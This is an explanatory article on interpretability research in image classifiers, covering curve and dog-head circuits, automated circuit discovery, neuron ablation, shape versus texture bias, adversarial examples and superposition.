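The replacement is the best evidence in the project that people can read an algorithm from weights. If the researchers had misunderstood the main mechanism, their neurons would probably have responded to the wrong shapes. But a matching response to drawn curves does not prove that the trained network computes its response in exactly the same way, or that InceptionV1 would classify photographs equally well with the replacement. The replacement's weaker handling of colour and texture suggests that some of the weights the researchers left out are useful.

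### Dogs' heads and blurred backgrounds

Curve detectors are simple features in layers near the input. Olah and colleagues traced a more complex circuit, which detects dogs' heads, through four layers. More than a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so the network has many neurons for parts of dogs.

One group of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirrored group to heads facing right. Each group has negative weights to the other, which sharpens the difference between them. One pair of neurons detects a head joined to a neck, and their weights make them respond only when the head is on the correct side. Later neurons have positive weights from both groups and respond to a head facing either way. The second-layer edge neurons combine two cases in the same way, responding to an edge whichever side is dark.

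The circuit responds to how the parts of a head are arranged. Gradient descent could have found a cruder neuron that added up eyes, fur and snouts anywhere in its receptive field. That neuron would also respond to heads facing either way, but it would respond to jumbled parts too. When Olah and colleagues removed the neuron for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right, which supports this account. The later head detectors also receive more direct connections from detectors for parts of heads, so the two mirrored routes are not their only input.

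Researchers can find features they did not expect, such as a family of neurons in layer 3a that respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* counts fifteen of them. They probably help detect the edges of objects, though this became clear only after they were found. In a photograph with a blurred background, the change from sharp to smooth often marks an object's edge, and the boundary detectors in 3b take input from these neurons.

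### Do other networks learn the same circuits?

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, the 19-layer VGG19 and a 50-layer residual network. They also found some of these simple features in networks trained to recognise places. They call this evidence anecdotal. Other researchers had shown that neurons in different networks can have highly correlated activations, but correlated neurons may detect different features. For example, a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would be correlated because dogs have fur. A proper test would compare the features in several layers of many networks, and the weights between them.

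A study of AlexNet offers some independent support for the idea that networks build shapes from simpler ones. In *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) examined a neuron that responds to concentric circles. They removed as many weights as they could while preserving its response to a chosen set of images. The neuron's responses to arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, while its responses to arcs of different sizes at the same rotation depended on the same set. A circle detector built from curve detectors should behave this way, and Olah and colleagues saw a circle detector in InceptionV1 that takes input from curve detectors.

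*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* found that a model of how neurons in V4, a region of the brain's visual cortex, respond to curved outlines also describes some of the units in an artificial network. Like real V4 neurons, those units tolerated changes in the outline's position. But similar responses do not imply similar wiring, so this is better evidence for universal features than for universal circuits.

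In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda accepts the modest universality claim that similar networks trained on similar data tend to find similar solutions. He thinks a bolder claim, that a manageable list of important circuits would describe how networks learn in general, is probably false.

### How much of InceptionV1 does this explain?

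In 2020 Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. They had covered about 80% of the first five layers and much less of the rest. He said that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network, and proposed InceptionV1 as the obvious one to try to understand fully.

The worked examples are the cases that went well. Curves are easy to draw and rotate, and their detectors come in symmetrical families. Even so, the team spent months on the curve detectors after expecting to need a week. They argue that a family's main function is usually obvious at a glance and that only the details take long, but they would not have found the flaws or tested the explanation with a glance.

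Weights are harder to interpret when a neuron responds to several different features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, and one circuit spreads a car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between features, and its value alone does not show which of them matter.

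Nanda also points out that the curve circuit runs only from pixels to a curve neuron, so it doesn't explain how the network classifies an image. A full account would have to continue to the class scores through the remaining layers, where most neurons are harder to explain.

### Finding circuits automatically

Researchers have since looked for circuits that reach the output, using computers for most of the search. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) introduced Vi-CD, a method for vision transformers. Its circuits are made up of attention heads, which move information between patches, and fully connected blocks, which process each patch. It does not examine individual weights. Every part adds its output to a running total that later parts can use, so each part is connected to every later one. The vision transformer ViT-B has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which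 makes about 2,000 connections on the simplified map that Vi-CD uses.

To find the circuit for zebras, the method works as follows:

1. Collect 128 pictures of zebras that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make a copy of each picture in which software has cut out the zebra and filled the hole with plausible background.
3. Run the network on both versions and record what each part outputs.
4. Choose one connection and replace what it carries for the original picture with what it carries for the copy.
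5. If the score for "zebra" barely changes, leave the connection out of the circuit for good. Otherwise restore it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the other connections.

In symbols, the input to part $v$ is

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big(i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $r_u(x)$ is the output of an earlier part $u$ on the original picture, $r_u(\tilde{x})$ is its output on the copy, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. For example, suppose a part receives 5 and 2 from two earlier parts when the zebra is present, and 1 and 2 when it is absent. Cutting the first connection reduces the total from 7 to 3. Cutting the second changes nothing, because it carries the same value either way. It may carry information about the grass, which is still in the copy. The method thus tends to find connections that respond to the animal and to discard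 those that respond only to its surroundings.

A circuit is faithful if the network still does the task when only the circuit receives information from the original picture. Żukowska and colleagues write this as

$$M(E) - M(E_C) \le \epsilon$$

where $M$ is the network's accuracy, $E$ is the full set of connections, $E_C$ is the circuit, and $\epsilon$ is the largest loss they accept. They chose connections by their effect on the class score but judged the finished circuit by accuracy, so that the search was not marking its own work.

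Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits in ViT-B with fewer than 10% of the connections, or at most about 200, kept nearly all of the accuracy. The best of the faster methods they tested needed about ten times as many connections for similar results. However, this accuracy was measured only on pictures of the circuit's own class, so a circuit could do well on zebras while also calling horses zebras. The researchers partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the merged circuits could tell the two classes apart without further training.

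They also tested whether they could use the circuits to change the model's behaviour. Writing a misleading word in large letters on a picture made OpenCLIP choose that word as its answer 39.1% of the time. The researchers found the circuit for this error and suppressed the signal for the added text in it. The error rate fell to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. When the words ran along the border of the picture, suppressing the signal reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Suppressing connections outside the circuit did not reduce the errors until the model's general performance had badly deteriorated.

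A second experiment gave a less clear result. It used captions with added weapon names, which the model wrongly matched with harmless pictures 11.7% of the time. Suppressing weapon circuits reduced the error rate to about 5%, but suppressing random connections also reduced it, to about 9%.

### The same search gives different circuits

Żukowska and colleagues ran the search 20 times for each class, with a different sample of 128 pictures each time. They compared the circuits by intersection over union, which Network Dissection uses for image regions, but counted connections instead of pixels. Circuits for the same class typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8. For example, two circuits of 200 connections that share 160 score 160/240, or 0.67. Of the connections, 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Connections from attention heads were the least stable. Larger samples of pictures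 gave more consistent circuits.

Żukowska and colleagues think the variation reflects real redundancy, with several overlapping circuits able to do the same job. They suggest treating the result as a range of plausible circuits instead of a single correct one. But the search may add to the variation, because each decision to drop a connection affects later ones, so a small early difference can grow. In either case, a single run does not identify a unique zebra circuit. The circuits still contain information about the classes, since those for two breeds of corgi overlap far more than those for a corgi and a revolver.

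The search also has to test every connection at least once, which takes a lot of compute for the largest models. The resulting circuits explain less than the work on curves did. The curve circuit shows what each neuron detects and why its weights produce that response, while a zebra circuit from Vi-CD shows which heads and blocks matter. Each of those heads and blocks is a large computation that still needs explaining.

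*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how the vision transformers OpenCLIP and DINOv2 recognise icons for abstract ideas, such as a burning face for "angry". To look inside the fully connected blocks, the researchers replaced each one with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the block's output as a sum of features from a dictionary. Each dictionary had 49,152 features, of which 1,024 could be active at once. A language model listed what was visible in each icon, and the researchers labelled each feature by the things it tended to occur with.

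In OpenCLIP's circuits, features for colours and simple shapes contributed the most in every layer, but the share of features for objects, text and abstract ideas grew gradually with depth. The shift from simple to complex features therefore also appears in a vision transformer, at least for icons, so small receptive fields cannot be its only cause.

Ding and colleagues then added random noise to the features that seemed to matter most. Strong noise in the features responsible for half of the measured contribution made the correct answer about seven times less probable, while the same noise in randomly chosen features had hardly any effect. They describe their circuits as useful approximations because transcoders can miss information or mix several features. In another test, they nearly restored the correct score by keeping a circuit and 3–4% of the strongly active features outside it, so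 part of the computation was outside the circuit.

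## Do the features people can name decide what the classifier says?

A network can represent a feature without using it. Suppose that Lipton's basketball classifier has one neuron for orange and another for round outlines, and calculates its score for "basketball" as

$$s = 3 \times \text{orange} + 0 \times \text{round}$$

Recordings of the activations would show that both neurons respond as their names suggest. But switching off the neuron for round outlines would not change the score, and the classifier would still call a traffic cone a basketball. Most of the evidence about what each layer represents comes from recordings like these. Researchers have to change either the network or the picture to find out which features the classifier's answer depends on.

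### Switching off the most selective neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether neurons that strongly prefer one class matter more than others. They measured each neuron's class selectivity as

$$S = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A neuron that responds only to one class scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0.

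Morcos and colleagues switched off neurons by fixing their activations at zero. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, losing a highly selective neuron did no more damage than losing an unselective one. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, losing a highly selective neuron did less damage. The correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43, mostly because of the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective neurons, or constructing images that activate single neurons, might be misleading.

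In experiments that removed neurons, networks that had memorised shuffled labels broke down sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures coped better with the loss of neurons than the five that did worst. A network that does well on new pictures therefore seems to depend less on any one neuron.

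### Damage to a single class

Average accuracy across all classes can hide a large effect on one class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off a neuron that responds to beds in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 types of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points.

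For more than half of the neurons in layer 5, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A neuron's selectivity was again a poor predictor of the overall drop in accuracy, but it did predict the drop for the worst-affected class. Some of these large drops could be due to chance, since the worst of 365 results is likely to be bad. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random mixtures of neurons and found a smaller drop for the worst-affected class.

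Bau and colleagues did a similar experiment on their scene-trained VGG-16. They ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how much each mattered for telling ski resorts from other places. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Neurons switched off | Ski resort or not (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
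| The 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network needed only 20 neurons in this layer to recognise most ski resorts, and its accuracy was close to chance without them. The same was true of the other classes, each with its own set of 20 neurons. Neurons that were important to many classes also matched named concepts more closely than neurons that were important to one class or none. This is good evidence that the trained network uses many of the neurons that match concepts people can name.

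### Could a network manage without selective neurons?

Switching off one neuron can understate its importance if others do the same job. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to the score for "bedroom", and the classifier picks "bedroom" whenever that score is above 1. Switching off either neuron leaves the answer unchanged, but switching off both changes it. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that switching off neurons in pairs often does more damage than the total from switching off each one separately.

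Ablation also cannot show whether a network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training, adding average selectivity to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha\,\bar{S}$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss and $\bar{S}$ is the average selectivity of the neurons outside the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

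In an 18-layer network trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even at 0.12, the network was about as accurate as it had been at 0.35. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, eventually to about 25%.

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the network had kept its selectivity by spreading it over combinations of neurons. They searched for the most selective combinations in each layer. On average, these also became less selective as the penalty grew, but they hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Information about the classes may therefore have remained easy to read near the output.

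In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found another difference between layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training set. It soon fell in the early and middle layers, where removing selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones. It stayed high in the last group of layers, where removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. Penalising selectivity from the start made the network learn worse, while a penalty from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. Many selective neurons in the earlier layers may therefore be left over from a stage when they helped the network learn.

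These results are compatible. A trained network can rely on its bed neuron to recognise bedrooms, even though different training could have produced an equally accurate network without such a neuron.

A neuron can also have a clear name but low class selectivity. In a network that sorts places into ten classes, a neuron for trees might have an average activation of 6 on five classes and 0 on the rest. Its selectivity would be only 0.38, although "trees" describes it perfectly. Curve detectors would score even lower. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding networks. This warning is fair for class selectivity, but Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features.

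Ablating the snow neuron removes its response to everything that activates it, not just snow. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier uses the neuron to recognize ski resorts, but not that it uses snow. To test whether it uses the snow, researchers have to change the picture.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

A classifier could recognise a cat by combining its ears, eyes and legs, which is the usual explanation, or by its fur alone. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

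Geirhos and colleagues made the pictures by style transfer, which uses a trained network to combine two images. For example, an algorithm adjusts a new image until its activations in the network resemble a cat photograph's in layout and elephant skin's in their statistics, regardless of position. The researchers started from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, all of which the four networks they tested had classified correctly, and produced 1,280 combinations in 16 classes.

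People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The score is the number of answers that matched the shape divided by the number that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Who classified the pictures | Answers by shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% |
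| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues then gave each ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. It was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted images, though not on blurred ones. Training on both ordinary and stylised pictures, then on ordinary ones alone, raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.1% to 76.7%. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use shape, but ordinary ImageNet training does little to make them do so.

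### Classifying from loose pieces

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed how little shape ImageNet requires. They built BagNets, which are versions of ResNet-50 that examine small patches of a picture separately. For each patch, the network calculates a score for every class, and it averages these scores over the whole picture:

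$$s_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} e_k(p)$$

Here $e_k(p)$ is the evidence for class $k$ in patch $p$, and $N$ is the number of patches. The arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the total. If each wheel adds 6 to the total for "bicycle" and a frame adds 4, a real bicycle with two wheels and a frame gets 16, while five loose wheels get 30.

A BagNet using patches of 33×33 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions 87.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 17×17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, which matches AlexNet. With patches of only 9×9 pixels, about 4% of the picture's width, it was still 70%.

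Because BagNets add up the scores of individual patches, people can see exactly which patches produced an answer. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, since many of the photographs show someone holding up a catch. They recognised book jackets mainly by the text, so they mistook T-shirts and websites for book jackets.

BagNets show that small pieces are enough to do well on ImageNet, but ordinary networks might still use more. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet. Its class scores correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. When they scrambled pictures but kept the local patterns, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. When they covered parts of a picture that were more than 30 pixels apart, the separate effects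 on VGG-16 nearly added up to the effect of covering the parts together, as they must in a BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more.

### Training can change the preference

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the cause of the preference for texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so convolution does not prevent a network from learning shape. Replacing convolution with attention in a ResNet-50 hardly changed its preference for texture.

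Changes to the training pictures had a larger effect. Standard ImageNet training shows the network random crops, some covering only 8% of the picture. Such a crop may cut off an animal's outline but keep its fur. Hermann and colleagues used larger crops, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. The share of answers ResNet-50 gave by shape rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, without any stylised pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

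They also tested whether networks that classified by texture still represented shape. Using activations from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a simple classifier could identify the shape in 77.9% of the conflicting pictures and the texture in only 65.6%, where guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. AlexNet usually classified the pictures by texture even though these activations contained information about shape. Shape became harder to identify from the activations of later layers.

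Some later models balance shape and texture more like people do. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report that their model set a new record for matching the human balance. Not all vision networks, therefore, prefer texture. Model size may not be the only cause of the difference, because Hermann and colleagues changed the preference a great deal without enlarging the network.

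### Preferring texture and needing it

A network might choose texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still need shape to recognise ordinary pictures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the pictures with conflicting clues cannot show whether it does, and that the test was also unfair. Style transfer adds colours and bits of outline along with texture, and it covers the background too, so the pictures contain more texture than shape. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which might have drawn their attention to shape.

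Experimental evidence supports the complaint about backgrounds. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes replacing the backgrounds with white and then gradually restoring them. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount of background restored.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one clue at a time in 800 ordinary pictures. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps most edges. This table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

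| | Shuffled 3×3 grid | Shuffled 6×6 grid | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part, and that modern training reduces this dependence. The result also suggests that ResNet-50 does not work simply like a BagNet. The pieces of a 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them should reduce the accuracy of a BagNet with small patches much less. However, shuffling also creates hard edges between pieces, which were absent from the training images and may cause some of the errors.

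Among networks trained for other purposes, those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. They estimate the damage from how well a fixed set of hand-designed measurements still separates the classes:

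$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

Jiang and colleagues compared blurring a picture with smoothly distorting it at equal levels of damage. They measured damage as the fraction by which $J$ falls, where $J$ is the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. For example, a blur that reduces $J$ from 2 to 1.5 does damage of 0.25. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blurring, which again suggests that they rely on texture.

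The adjustment may not be the main reason for the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues also replaced both of the original manipulations. Four of the five networks already lost more from blurring in a pilot test without matched damage. Blurring also removes some shape. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, it preserved about 66% of the shape signal, compared with 80% for their own filter.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question both the original pictures and the score. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They made separate pictures of clear shapes and clear textures, from classes that people could easily recognise by one or the other. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture score of 0.77 on the original pictures but 0.49 on the new ones, which is almost no preference.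 OpenCLIP and DINOv2 preferred shape on the new pictures.

A standard ResNet-50 uses texture to classify the pictures that Geirhos and colleagues made, but this does not establish that it mostly uses texture on ordinary photographs. The evidence that it depends on fine local detail is stronger than the evidence for any particular split of that detail into texture and shape. The same detail can count as either, since the outline of an eye is shape but many eyes side by side would be a texture.

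### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples raise a harder problem for named features, because the change that alters the answer has no name and is often invisible. An attacker uses backpropagation to find how each pixel affects the loss, then changes the pixels slightly to make the loss larger:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the change and $\varepsilon$ the most that any pixel value may move.

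Many very small changes to a picture can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a picture, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every number by one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale, in whichever direction raises the score, raises it by about 1,505 in total. A real network is more complicated, but it responds to small changes somewhat like a weighted sum does.

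Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples, which many researchers regarded as faults in the network, come from real patterns in the data. They call these patterns non-robust features. Such a pattern helps to predict the label, but a tiny change to the picture can reverse it. Suppose a faint pattern measures 1 on average in cats and −1 in dogs, and an invisible change can shift it by 3. The pattern helps to classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can lower it from 1 to −2 in a picture of a cat, so that a classifier relying on it would label the picture a dog.

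Their main experiment works as follows:

1. Take a picture of a dog and choose another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until a trained network classifies the picture as a cat.
3. Label the picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do the same with the other training pictures, train a new network on them, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

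To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, yet the new network learned to classify ordinary pictures from it. It must have learned from the invisible changes, because the visible content had no connection with the labels.

In another version, the wrong label depended on the original class, so every dog might be labelled a cat. A network that learned from the visible content would label an ordinary dog a cat. The networks still generalised to ordinary pictures, which again suggests that they had learned from the invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept only the robust features. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some resistance to attacks.

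The experiment is convincing evidence that some patterns people can't see carry real information about the classes, but it is weaker evidence about adversarial examples in general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no such pattern and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether the patterns are useful beyond training with labels. They were extracted from networks trained that way and may suit it especially well. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The paper concludes that the patterns are not real features in this sense.

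*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A nose detector could be easy to fool and still respond to noses. If this is right, part of the problem is that the network detects nameable features unreliably, not that it uses a completely separate set of clues.

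Bau and colleagues connect the attacks with their ablation results, finding that an attack on a classifier can be understood as an attack on the neurons that matter most for a class. The neurons for snow and mountains could therefore still determine whether the output is "ski resort", even when an attacker has activated them without adding snow or mountains to the picture.

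## Why do some neurons respond to things that seem unrelated?

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated. The standard example is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (usually written 4e:55), which responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle property. They rejected the idea because feature visualisation had produced images of cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have nothing obvious in common.

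They also found a circuit that seemed to show how such neurons arise. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. It feeds into several neurons in the next layer that seem to detect mainly dogs, and that layer has no equally clean car detector. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, so trouble telling them apart doesn't explain the mixed neurons.

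Olah and colleagues proposed that a network can use fewer neurons by mixing unrelated features, such as those for cars and dogs, in the same neurons. They called this superposition. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place in an image, so later layers could still distinguish them.

### Descriptions made of several concepts

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends partly on the words available to describe it. In Network Dissection, a neuron that responds to sinks, baths and toilets gets only one of the three names. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed descriptions that join concepts with "and", "or" and "not". They scored each description by intersection over union, as Network Dissection does. Their 1,105 concepts made far too many combinations to try them all, so they built descriptions one concept at a time, keeping the ten best at each step.

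For one neuron, the label "river" scored 0.08 and "water" scored 0.14. Combining them as "water or river" raised the score to 0.15, and "(water or river) and not blue" raised it to 0.16. Network Dissection had labelled another neuron "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A description combining ten concepts scored 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

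Mu and Andreas applied the method to the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer residual network trained to recognise places. Descriptions of up to ten concepts raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, so most of the neurons' behaviour still had no explanation. They then inspected 128 neurons chosen at random:

| What the concepts in the description share | Example | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
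| Meaning and appearance | Skyscraper, lighthouse or water tower | 50 |
| Appearance only | Cradle, bus or fire escape | 28 |
| One concept, narrowed by an exception | Water or river, but not blue | 10 |
| At least some are unrelated | Operating room, castle or bathroom | 40 |

By this count, 40 of the neurons (31%) were polysemantic, but some of them may respond to a shared property that nobody recognised. The labels "cradle, bus or fire escape" seem as unrelated as "operating room, castle or bathroom". Mu and Andreas realised from the pictures that the neuron with the first set of labels detects vertical rails, for which their collection had no label.

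A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly argues that a network may use concepts that people don't have, and that someone who had never studied thermodynamics would not recognise a signal that tracked entropy. The neuron that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found responding to cars' wheels, cows' legs and cats' paws could be a simpler case, since all three touch the ground.

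### Five features in two neurons

Superposition is a different explanation, in which the features sharing a neuron really are unrelated. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in small networks trained on artificial data, where they knew what all the features were. One of these networks had to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them:

$$x' = \max(0,\; W^\top W x + b)$$

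Here $x$ lists how active each feature is, $W$ is a grid of weights with two rows and five columns, $b$ is a list of biases, and $x'$ is the network's reconstruction of $x$. Each column of $W$ gives one feature a direction in a plane. When features were often active together, the network represented only the two most important ones, with directions at right angles. When features were rarely active, it could represent all five, with directions spaced 72° apart.

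We can call the features A, B, C, D and E, in order around the circle, and give each direction a length of 1. If only A is active, the reading for any feature is the cosine of the angle between its direction and A's. This is 0.31 for B and E, which are 72° from A, and −0.81 for C and D, which are 144° from A. If two features are active, their effects on each reading add up.

| Active features | Reading for A | B | C | D | E |
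|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only A is active, its neighbours B and E each get a false reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes these and leaves 0.69 for A. The same bias works when A and B are both active.

The network fails when A and C are both active, because their directions are 144° apart and largely cancel. A and C each get a value of only 0.19, while B, which is inactive but lies between them, gets 0.62. After the threshold is applied, the network outputs only B. Lowering the threshold would not help, since any threshold low enough to pass A and C would also pass B. The same failure occurs for all five of the ten possible pairs whose directions are 144° apart.

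This causes more errors when features are often active together. If each of the five features is active half the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in 81% of inputs. If each is active 1% of the time, this happens in only about 0.1% of inputs. The network then represents five features instead of two, with only an occasional error.

The scheme also makes the neurons polysemantic. Suppose A points along the first neuron's axis. That neuron outputs 1 for A and 0.31 for B or E, so a researcher would see it respond to three unrelated things. If the features were equally important, another arrangement of them around the circle would have worked equally well, so it is arbitrary that B and E share a neuron with A.

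A real layer has hundreds of neurons, and the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the conditions as

$$\text{active features} \ll \text{neurons} \ll \text{features}$$

where ≪ means "far fewer than". With more features than neurons, it is impossible for every feature to have a neuron to itself. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the network must also tolerate some interference, so rare features are the natural candidates for sharing, while common ones may need cleaner directions.

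The toy model proves that training can produce superposition when these conditions hold. It cannot show that superposition produced 4e:55.

### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata, a member of the original team, reversed his position in an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that the cat-and-car neuron and the car-to-dog circuit were both misread.

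He now thinks that 4e:55 detects a sharp V shape. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, in *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), explains that foxes' faces and rising flames or jets of water also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes suppress it. According to another Chinese outlet, 雷峰网 (Leiphone), in *推翻一切！* (2026), the Goodfire researchers reached this conclusion by adjusting feature visualisation so that the constructed image activates the network along the same route as real photographs, and by looking at what suppresses the neuron most. On this account, the whiskers and fur in the older images came from the optimisation, which drifted towards animals because ImageNet contains so many of them.

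The older images were weak evidence because feature visualisation can add details that have nothing to do with a neuron. The original team had too little reason to rule out a shared shape as the explanation.

The V-shape explanation also needs more evidence. Many photographs contain a V, so the description may be too broad, like "animal" for a dog neuron. A shared shape would also have to explain why the neuron responds to cats' legs. A better test, based on the work on curve detectors, would be to draw plain Vs at different angles and measure the neuron's response. If they activate 4e:55 about as strongly as cats' faces do, the shape alone is enough to activate it. If the response stays weak until someone adds whiskers or headlights, the original description was closer to the truth.

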